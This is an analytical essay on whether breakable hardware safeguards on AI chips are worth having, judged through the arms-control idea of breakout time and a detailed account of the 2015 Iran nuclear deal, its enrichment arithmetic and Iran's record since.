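# Breakout time as a measure of what breakable AI chip safeguards are worth

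## AI chips, training runs and safeguards that can be broken

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break its limits, to reach the result those limits forbid. Arms-control analysts developed the measure for nuclear programmes, where the result is enough material for one bomb, and negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set its limits to keep that time at a year or more. The measure also applies to limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and lawmakers want to enforce these limits through the specialised chips used to train AI, by adding features that report on the chips' use or restrict it. Such a feature is a hardware safeguard, also called a "hardware-enabled mechanism" or "on-chip governance". A state that holds the chips could try to remove the safeguards and train a forbidden system. The safeguards' value depends on how long that would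 take, how soon other states would know, and whether they could respond in the time left.

### Chips and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing many thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that leading AI developers use. It calls them GPUs (graphics processing units) because the design grew out of chips for video games. Engineers also call AI chips "accelerators".

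An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the process that sets them. The chips pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, shift every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), formally defines a training run as a workload, often spread over many chips, that uses large quantities of data to train a model for some task. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a chip.

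A rough calculation shows why the largest training runs need so many chips. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a run gets 40% of that peak in practice, 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15), or 2.5 × 10^11, seconds of chip time. One H100 would need almost 8,000 years, 30,000 would need a little over three months, and 100,000 would need about a month. Newer chips are several times faster, but developers have used much of that gain for larger runs.

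A training cluster also needs links between chips that are far faster than ordinary internet connections. Each chip handles part of the data or the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin.

All this makes chips an attractive point of control. They can be counted, shipped and inspected, whereas code and data are easy to copy and hide. Petrie and Aarne (2025) add, in *Part II* of a three-part study of one such safeguard, that the chip supply chain is highly concentrated. CNAS concludes that a small number of allied countries could put safeguards into all cutting-edge AI chips. This applies only to the cutting edge, because China designs and makes its own AI chips, which won't contain the safeguards that American firms build into theirs.

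### The main safeguards

Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from within about 100 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key or otherwise faking the signature. Real networks are less direct, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but a location check cannot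 detect a state training a forbidden model on chips kept at their declared address.

An operating licence that expires goes further, because the chip stops working when the licence runs out. In the CNAS design, a security module on the chip checks for a current licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. They can disable a chip in a foreign data centre by withholding the next key, without needing access to the site. Petrie and Aarne think that a simple version might work on existing chips through an update to their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Two features that some devices already have would help. Secure Boot lets a device run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection keeps the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks the licence check. Enforcing the expiry date also requires a clock that the owner cannot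 stop.

Training a large model requires a cluster of chips to work as one machine, so a safeguard can limit how chips are linked. A chip could run at full speed alone or within a small fixed group, and block fast connections to any chip outside the group. Its owner could still run finished models on it, but could not easily join 30,000 such chips in one training run. The US export rules of October 2022 used a cruder limit, covering a powerful chip only if its links exceeded a set speed. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market. The US government dropped the link-speed test a year later. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went on to train its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, with software that made the most of the slower links. A cap on link speed therefore makes training somewhat less efficient. A fixed group would reduce efficiency much more, though engineers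 are also working on ways to train over slow connections.

The most ambitious design is flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A guarantee processor, a small computer next to the AI chip or inside it, monitors what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from physical attack. In the stronger version, which Petrie and Aarne call the interlock design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the path that carries data in and out of the chip. It therefore doesn't rely on the chip's own record of its work, and it could block a workload that breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne work through a rule that counts FLOP across many chips training one model, as a limit on the size of training runs would require. The rules can be changed later only if enough of the parties named in advance approve. Outsiders would learn whether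 a developer had followed the rules without seeing the model or the data.

### Three kinds of tamper protection

All of these safeguards fail if the owner can open the device and remove them, so they depend heavily on the physical protection around them.

A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it but does not stop them, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, like a bank safe, which a thief can open with enough time and the right tools. A tamper-responding device disables itself when attacked. Some of the boxes guards use to carry cash work this way, spraying the banknotes with dye if someone forces the lid. A chip could respond by erasing its secret keys or permanently disabling its processor.

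How much protection a chip needs depends on whether its owner minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne regard tamper evidence as sufficient for verifying what chips have done, provided someone inspects the seals, because an owner who tampered with a large number of devices could not expect to hide it. Guaranteeing how chips will be used in the future requires more, because an owner who has decided to break the guarantee openly does not care about broken seals. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker gets through. CNAS similarly distinguishes between covertly and openly adversarial settings. It treats tamper evidence as the feasible next step wherever occasional inspections are possible, with stronger protection to follow in later generations of chips.

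### Two ways to use them

A supplier can require buyers to accept safeguards on exported chips as a condition of sale, usually to keep the chips away from countries that the supplier's government has barred. CNAS considers this the most promising near-term use of safeguards. The adversaries are mainly smugglers and front companies, who depend on secrecy, so even a safeguard that only reports can hurt them.

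Rival states could also accept safeguards on their own chips as part of an agreement that limits training, though CNAS places this later. With their consent, the agreement can include inspections and declared sites. The design also has to meet higher demands, since no government will run its most important computers on a rival's sealed hardware without some assurance about what is inside. Petrie and Aarne therefore insist that flexHEG be open to audit, have no back doors for surveillance or remote control, and accept only updates that the agreed parties have approved. An agreement also has to cover every large stock of chips, including those that the parties make at home.

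Breakout time matters most under an agreement, because a party that decides to leave already has the chips lawfully on its own soil and can use state laboratories to try to unlock them. Much the same problem arises with export safeguards once chips have been smuggled into a country whose government wants them unlocked.

### What exists in late 2026

Much of the underlying technology is already in use. CNAS notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features. Those features keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, for example, and let Google verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

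Of the four safeguards, only the location check has been deployed on a significant number of AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia presented monitoring software, now named Fleet Intelligence, which it described as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. The software estimates a chip's location from the signal delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an internet address can be located, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, outside the United States, and said the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about as many chips as a single very large training run might use. The company gave no start date and did not explain how audits would check locations, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio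 per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted. The software only reads data from the chips, so it cannot stop a chip from running.

The main legislation is the US Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and was close to becoming law in early December 2026. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported from unnamed sources that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed in the first days of December to put it into the final version of the annual defence bill. The sources also said that the Act had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet released the final text of this one or voted on it.

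The best public guide to the contents is probably the version Huizenga (2026) offered in the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though the final wording may differ. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require that every covered AI chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted it. The term is broad enough to include signal-based location checks, periodic on-site audits and sworn statements from a reliable American company. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits let a cheat move chips before the auditors arrive. That seems right to the extent that the Commerce Department relies on announced audits.

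Huizenga's text serves only the first use, a supplier watching its exports. Its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, and it does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary would have to estimate what it would cost to tamper with the mechanisms or get around them at scale, which bears directly on breakout time.

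Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to propose a bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The chip industry's trade association had called even the tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

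Operating licences for AI chips, fixed limits on linking and flexHEG are otherwise still designs. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could close the main gap, the lack of adequate protection against tampering, with 18 months to four years of work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to dominate from the day a manufacturer starts in earnest. That allows one to four years to change the leading designs and, on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones. Retrofitted parts or new firmware would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

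Even fully developed safeguards would probably not withstand a strong state. CNAS concedes that commercial versions of these technologies do not typically aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a state that holds the chips has that access for as long as it likes. Estimates of how long the better protections would last vary widely, but few people in the field would promise that they would hold forever. If a determined government can eventually defeat any of these safeguards, is the delay still worth having?

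## Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal and the one-year standard

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had to answer a similar question about centrifuges. Iran had been enriching uranium for about eight years, and no agreement could erase its engineers' knowledge or make a dash for the bomb impossible. The realistic goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, was therefore to make a dash harder and less attractive. To set specific limits, the negotiators had to decide how long a dash should take and then work out how much equipment and uranium Iran could keep.

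### What the clock measures

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Diplomats called these six powers the P5+1, for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) reproduces the text of the agreement.

The negotiators counted only the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, as a gas, at its declared sites and from its declared material. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the core with the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. The Arms Control Association estimates that these steps would take several months or longer. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, reports that some analysts estimate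 two years, while others suspect that Iran has already done most of the work.

The negotiators probably measured enrichment and left out the later steps, even though those take a long time, because enrichment was the part they could limit and check. Inspectors can count the machines in a declared plant and weigh the uranium. A state can hide the later steps much more easily than it can hide a large enrichment plant.

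The amount of material used to calculate breakout time is the "significant quantity" defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. This is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% U-235, so a significant quantity is 25 / 0.9, or about 28 kg, of weapons-grade uranium.

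Outside experts have long argued that a smaller amount would be enough for a bomb, and Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas used this argument against the deal. Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, replied in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that Iran would probably want to be certain its first bomb would work, having risked so much to make it.

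### The arithmetic

Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Iran separates the two with centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many of them in cascades. A cascade splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste stream called the tails.

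Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). To get P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, leaving T kilograms of tails, takes

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where p, t and f are the shares of U-235 in the product, tails and feed, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the uranium gets closer to being purely one or the other, so the formula measures how far the cascade has pulled them apart. No U-235 disappears on the way, which means that each kilogram of product needs (p − t) / (f − t) kilograms of feed.

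Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711% U-235), with tails of 0.4%, takes 288 kg of feed and leaves 287 kg of tails. The formula then gives 1.76 + 287.1 × 5.473 − 288.1 × 4.869, or about 170 SWU. Henderson gets 170.42 from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. So 28 kg of product takes about 4,800 SWU, which analysts often round up to 5,000.

The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. Outsiders could only estimate how much work an IR-1 does in a year. Olli Heinonen, who used to run the IAEA's inspections, gives an observed range of 0.75 to 1 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The United States used 0.9 to 1.0 and Iran used 0.66, according to Heinonen and Henderson in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. At 0.9 SWU each,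 the 5,060 machines do 4,554 SWU a year. Dividing the 4,800 SWU needed by that rate gives 1.05 years, or just over twelve months.

Breakout time depends a lot on that last number. Tehran's figure of 0.66 SWU gives about 17 months, while 1.0 gives about 11. Heinonen and Henderson also cite a remark by Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, which they take to imply 1.3 SWU and a breakout time of seven or eight months. Nephew considers about 1 SWU a fair average. He argues that Iran wanted a large stock of enriched uranium as quickly as possible, to present the world with a fait accompli, and so had little reason to run its machines below their real capacity. His argument is fairly persuasive for the years before 2015. For later years, the deal required Iran and the IAEA to agree on a way of measuring the machines' performance, so that a significant improvement would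 break the limit.

### Why the stockpile matters as much as the machines

Iran could start from the tonnes of partly enriched uranium it already held instead of natural uranium. The table keeps the same 5,060 machines at 0.9 SWU and changes only the starting material.

| Starting material | Work per kg of 90% uranium | Work for 28 kg | Uranium needed as feed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711% U-235) | 170 SWU | 4,770 SWU | 8 tonnes | 12.6 months |
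| Enriched to 3.67% | 63 SWU | 1,770 SWU | 770 kg | 4.7 months |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 18 SWU | 500 SWU | 130 kg | under 6 weeks |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because the cascades have the most material to process then. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium requires 288 kg of natural uranium, but only 27 kg of uranium at 3.67%, a typical level for reactor fuel, and less than 5 kg at 19.75%. A state that has reached 3.67% has done about 63% of the work for a bomb, and one that has reached 19.75% has done about 90%. Henderson calculates that a somewhat larger plant, with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, would take one month to complete the last step from 19.75%.

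Iran's stocks before the deal were large by this measure. According to *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iran held 196 kg of gas enriched to nearly 20% in November 2013. It contained about 130 kg of uranium, almost exactly enough feed for one significant quantity. Iran diluted this material or converted it to oxide under an interim agreement, but in 2015 it still had about 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched gas, enough feed for six weapons.

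The negotiators therefore had to limit both the stockpile and the centrifuges. By the formula, cutting Iran to 5,060 centrifuges but leaving the stockpile alone would have meant a breakout time of under five months. Removing the stockpile but leaving Iran's roughly 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges in place would have let it make a bomb's worth from natural uranium in about three and a half months.

The deal capped the stockpile at 300 kg of gas enriched to no more than 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms. That much gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, around a quarter of the feed needed for one weapon. Starting with this stockpile shortens the simple estimate from a little over twelve months to about ten and a half. The official estimate stayed at roughly a year partly because real cascades perform worse than the formula predicts. Iran had arranged its cascades at Natanz, its main enrichment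 plant, to make low-enriched uranium, and it had never made weapons-grade uranium. The Belfer Center chapter also reports that some independent experts thought Iran could take a few months off the estimate by rearranging the cascades, improving the IR-1 or reinstalling machines from storage.

### The limits and how long they were to last

For ten years Iran could keep 6,104 centrifuges installed, down from about 19,500, and only the 5,060 at Natanz could enrich uranium. For fifteen years it could not enrich beyond 3.67%, hold more than 300 kg of the product, or enrich at all at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, quoted by JTA, said the stockpile limit meant a 98% cut. Iran also had to dismantle its larger test cascades of newer centrifuges, which it expected to be three to five times as productive as the IR-1. It could still test small numbers of its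 most advanced designs but could not accumulate enriched uranium from the tests. Separate provisions covered plutonium, the other material for a bomb. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, also by Nephew, puts breakout using plutonium at many years.

The deal let Iran keep its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring, and Kuperman called it laughable to assume that Iran would leave them there during a breakout. Nephew agreed that Iran would use them, but said that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes a long time and that inspectors would quickly notice. In its two fastest years, Iran had installed about 5,000 and then 6,000 centrifuges.

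This reply only partly answers the objection. If Iran reinstalled centrifuges at its fastest past rate of 6,000 a year, and each one worked immediately, the simple estimate would fall from a little over twelve months to about nine. The US government said it had allowed for reinstallation in its own figure, but it did not publish the calculation.

Negotiators could adjust individual limits as long as breakout time stayed at one year or more. In Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks* (2015), a US official calls breakout time the "fundamental redline" and explains that a concession on one limit had to be offset on another. Each of the six powers ran its own model of Iran's programme and kept the details from the others, but the official says their results were remarkably similar.

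The one-year figure applied only to the first ten years. After that, Iran could begin to replace its IR-1s with better machines, and breakout time would gradually fall. In *Uranium*, some contributors expected it to reach two to three months by year fifteen, the same as before the deal, while others thought it might be a few weeks. The limits did not last that long, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran then began to exceed them.

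### Detection in time to respond

Long before the Iran talks, arms-control officials were already judging agreements by whether a breach would come to light in time for a response.

In 1988 the US Senate was debating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, told senators that he considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the same period, sets nearly the same requirement, that the United States detect such violations "in time to respond as necessary". It adds that the ability to do so deters violations.

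Nitze's test allows some cheating. According to a press report, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told senators that no verification system could rule out a few hidden missiles somewhere in the Soviet Union. But he expected that hiding enough missiles to matter would be very costly and risky. The Soviet military would also trust the hidden missiles less each year, because it could not flight-test them.

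The IAEA puts numbers on the time available. Its glossary defines conversion time as the time a state needs to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The estimates are:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
- 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of the same materials, such as oxides
- 1 to 3 months if the material is in used reactor fuel
- 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium

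These figures assume that the state has prepared everything else beforehand, including the conversion plants and the bomb's non-nuclear parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that, under those assumptions, the IAEA wants its detection time to roughly match the conversion time. For inspection planning, the agency traditionally rounded the estimates to goals of one month for fresh weapons-usable material, three months for weapons-usable material in used fuel and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. Inspectors visit often enough to discover a sudden diversion within the period set for each material. The purpose is largely deterrence, since a government that expects early detection has less reason to divert material, although the IAEA concedes that nobody can really quantify this effect.

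Breakout time ends when a state has enough weapons-grade uranium gas for one bomb, while conversion time runs until the bomb's metal parts are ready. By the IAEA's figures, a state that had just finished a breakout would need another one to three weeks to produce the parts. The Arms Control Association's estimate of several months or longer is much higher because it includes assembling and delivering the weapon and doesn't assume that Iran had everything ready.

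Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, defined breakout capability for the Iran talks in *Inflection Point* as the point at which Iran could make the material for a bomb so quickly or so secretly that other countries could not detect it and respond in time. On this definition, the number of months that is safe depends on how long detection and response take.

### Why a year

Early proposals were lower. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on arms control until June 2013, wrote that the limits should keep breakout time at a minimum of 6 to 12 months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). In February 2014 Gary Samore, until recently the top White House official on weapons of mass destruction, predicted that the administration would settle for a year. He explained in Bloomberg's *Obama Weapons Expert* that a year's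 notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility".

The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* recounts how the figure became policy over the following year. In October 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry called a minimum of one year "a very clear standard" that would give the United States a chance to respond. By early 2015 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, was calling it the six powers' key red line.

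No official seems to have explained publicly why the figure was twelve months and not nine or fifteen. A reporter asked about this at a briefing in March 2015, and PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a column hostile to the talks, quotes the reply. The official said the decision was so old that they would have to go back and check, and then described a classified model that the national laboratories had validated. This doesn't really answer the question, because a model of centrifuges can estimate how long a breakout would take, but not how much time other governments need to respond.

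According to the Wisconsin Project, the one-year figure is based on the assumption that within that time other states would detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, take military action.

If Iran made no effort to hide a breach, Heinonen estimated that the IAEA would notice within two weeks at worst, and that its governing board would take another week or two to act, for example by referring the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran tried to conceal the breach, inspectors might have to rely on testing environmental samples for traces of highly enriched uranium. He expected the first results to take at least two months and a second set, to confirm them, another month. He concluded that this would leave only three or four months to act, based on his estimate of seven to eight months for the breakout time. With a breakout time of a full year, the same delays would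 leave about eight months.

Diplomacy would use up some of that time. Heinonen and Henderson write that the IAEA and the American agencies have to reach a technical judgment, political leaders have to accept it, and those leaders then have to persuade other governments. They expected that establishing almost any violation would take several months. Heinonen, former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh also argued, in an article that Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* reposts, that a year might not be enough to detect and reverse a violation.

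Of the possible responses to a breakout, sanctions were the least suited to a one-year warning. Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist whom the Wisconsin Project cites, called it "illusory" to think that new sanctions could change the Iranian leadership's mind within a year. He argued that a government willing to break an agreement openly at an inspected site would have decided that the stakes were worth more than any financial penalty. One speaker at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) hearing likewise accepted that a one-year warning would give the United States time to respond, but expected that only a military option would be left. The administration preferred to keep the choice open, and Moniz wrote in *A nuclear deal that offers a safer world* that the agreement took no response off the table, "sanctions, diplomacy or other".

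Force is the fastest response, at least against a known site. Even if detection and diplomacy took half the year, months would remain for air strikes. The one-year standard therefore depended heavily on a credible threat of force, as the Wisconsin Project also concluded. Without that threat, a year would have been too short for other forms of pressure to work.

The one-year standard was probably in part a military judgment and in part a number that the administration thought it could defend in Congress. In *Prospects for the Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, a speech that June, Samore (2014) called breakout time a "somewhat artificial and arbitrary" way to judge a deal, because he thought Iran was more likely to build a secret plant than to break out openly. He still expected everyone to judge the deal by it, since both supporters and opponents could cite a simple number. His conversations with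 congressional staff had convinced him that a breakout time of at least a year, lasting at least a decade, was "politically defensible".

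## What the Iranian record shows about the measure

Supporters and opponents of the deal both criticised breakout time, sometimes on the same grounds. In February 2015, during the talks, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, argued that a promise of a one-year breakout time meant almost nothing. Kelsey Davenport, who supports the deal, warned in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that the estimates can mislead. Since 2015 Iran's breakout time has fallen from a year to about a week, and Israel and the United States have bombed its enrichment plants, so there is now some evidence on who was right.

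### One bomb's worth of material

Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, so one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium would give it very little, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. It would have to test the bomb to prove the design worked, which would reveal its intentions and leave it with no weapon to deter an attack. Two bombs' worth would be enough only if the test succeeded. North Korea had two failed tests in a row, and the institute considered even three bombs' worth a gamble for Iran. The Arms Control Association also thinks it highly improbable that Iran would break out for a single weapon. Producing enough uranium for several would take longer and give other states more chances to notice.

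Breakout time also leaves out the later steps to a weapon, though this made little difference in 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service brief *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American intelligence agencies thought that those steps would take Iran about a year and that it could do them while it enriched uranium. The estimated breakout time and the estimated time to a bomb were therefore both about a year. They diverged later, when Iran could enrich much faster but still had most of the other work to do.

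The Arms Control Association worries that governments will treat the end of breakout as their last chance to act, and bomb Iran while they still have months to negotiate. But it says that Iran could hide the steps after breakout more easily, and that outsiders would find progress on them harder to measure. A government that waited for those steps would have more time to negotiate but much worse information about Iran's progress.

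### Secret plants and slow breaches

The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. According to an older Congressional Research Service report, the US government long thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, a route known as sneak-out, because the IAEA would almost certainly detect a dash at the declared ones.

This is probably the most serious objection, since a limit on declared centrifuges does not slow a hidden plant. Defenders of the deal can reply that its inspections covered sneak-out and that limits on the declared plants pushed Iran towards a slower and riskier route. American and IAEA officials said they were confident of detecting either route, and neither group has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment.

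How good this reply is depends on what the hidden plant starts with. Suppose it has 200 advanced centrifuges, each five times as productive as an IR-1, with a combined capacity of about 900 SWU a year. By the standard formula, it would need more than five years to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, but about seven weeks from uranium enriched to 60%. Limits on the declared stockpile therefore slow sneak-out too, provided inspectors can confirm that none of the material has gone missing.

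The Foreign Policy Research Institute described other ways Iran could get around the breakout-time constraint. Heinonen had said that Iran might hold thousands of undeclared advanced centrifuges, or the parts for them. Iran could also move slowly, for example by claiming a fault in the plant that converted its low-enriched uranium and letting the stock grow past the cap, expecting that no one would go to war over inaction. Or it could enrich at Fordow, which would take longer, but the mountain might protect the plant from an air attack.

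### Assumptions, intentions and expiry dates

Analysts who read the same inspection reports can calculate very different breakout times. They have to assume how quickly Iran could rearrange its cascades, how many machines would break as it did so, how fast it could add more, and how much uranium it would waste in making the weapon. Shortly before the interim deal of 2013, US officials put breakout time at two to three months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group run by the former inspector David Albright, calculated that it could be as short as 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used all the nearly 20% enriched uranium it still held, according to the International Business Times' *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*.

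Estimates of how long surplus machines would stay out of use were no more certain. Albright's institute could not find a way to disable centrifuges that would take Iran more than six months to reverse, and North Korea had undone many similar measures faster than expected.

An error of a factor of two in breakout time matters a great deal to a government planning its response, but less to negotiators comparing two sets of limits, because the same assumptions apply to both. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the concept had been useful for structuring the talks on enrichment.

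Breakout time does not measure whether a state wants a bomb. The Arms Control Association points out that every country has a breakout time, and that a government decides whether to build weapons by weighing threats, drawbacks and benefits. Limits on a nuclear program still have some value when others misjudge that decision, because the limits apply whatever the government intends.

Critics also attacked the deal because its limits would expire. President Obama admitted that by years 13 to 15 breakout time would have "shrunk almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated in *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* that it would fall below three weeks by year 16, or around 2031, even if Iran obeyed every rule. The centre considered anything under about four weeks dangerous, because the deal's procedure for resolving disputes took 30 days. Supporters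 replied that some of the inspections would continue indefinitely. The critics had a good argument about the terms of the deal, but it hardly counts against breakout time as a measure, since it showed the problem years in advance.

### The estimates since 2013

From July 2019, just over a year after the United States left the deal, the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the limits. In April 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. The table compares estimates of breakout time with estimates of the time to a bomb.

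| When | Breakout time | Time to a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013, before the interim deal | 2 to 3 months | up to a year |
| 2016 to early 2019, under the deal | about 12 months | about a year |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | about 2 years |
| Spring 2022 | as little as a week | about a year |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | several months |
| May and June 2025, before the strikes | probably under a week | 3 to 6 months |
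| May 2026, after the strikes | no official figure | 9 months to a year |

Most of the figures are American, but the two-year figure for 2020 comes from a leaked Israeli assessment. The March 2023 row comes from testimony by General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, who did not explain his assumptions about the bomb. The estimates also differ on what counts as a bomb, so small changes in the right-hand column mean little. But the general pattern is fairly clear. Between 2016 and 2025, breakout time fell by a factor of fifty or more, while the time to a bomb fell by perhaps a factor of two to four. Anyone who watched only breakout time would have thought Iran had come much closer to a weapon than it had.

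Most of the fall in breakout time came from the stockpile. Uranium enriched to 60% has already had about 97% of the enrichment work needed to make it weapons-grade. By the formula, even the 5,060 old centrifuges the deal allowed could have turned that material into one bomb's worth in about ten days.

Some of the lost breakout time also could not be recovered. By late 2021, US officials had concluded that a restored deal would give a breakout time of less than a year, according to Iran International's *US Officials*. Iran could have given up the uranium and dismantled the new centrifuges, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned. Einhorn said that nothing in a restored deal could compensate for this, though he thought six months would still be enough to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary.

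### A short breakout time without a bomb

From early 2022 until June 2025, Iran could probably have made enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks, but no one has shown that it tried. A public US intelligence assessment in 2025 found that Iran was not building a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*).

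There are several possible reasons for this. The Arms Control Association thought in 2020 that Iran was breaching the limits to win relief from sanctions, because it told the IAEA about each step in advance and could reverse it. Iran may also have feared an attack. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had argued that a government would be more afraid to start a dash if its opponents had time only for bombing than if they had a year to deliberate. Iran's three years at the edge without a dash are consistent with that argument, but equally consistent with a government that wanted the option of a bomb but not a bomb. Inspectors also still had access to Iran's declared enrichment plants, which made a secret dash there very difficult.

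There were some signs that Iran was moving toward a bomb. American intelligence reports, for example, stopped including a statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Still, the Iranian case is decent evidence that a short breakout time does not by itself lead to a bomb, at least while inspectors are present and the threat of attack is credible. It covers only one country over about three years, so it can't show how likely a dash for a bomb would be elsewhere.

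### How other states responded

Iran never openly dashed for a bomb, so nobody has tested whether a year would have been enough to stop it. Its breakout time shrank gradually, and other states were slow to respond. Israel first bombed the plants on 13 June 2025, almost six years after the IAEA confirmed the first breaches and more than three years after the American estimate of breakout time fell to one week. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council only in September 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute was right that limited breaches could continue for a long time without starting a war.

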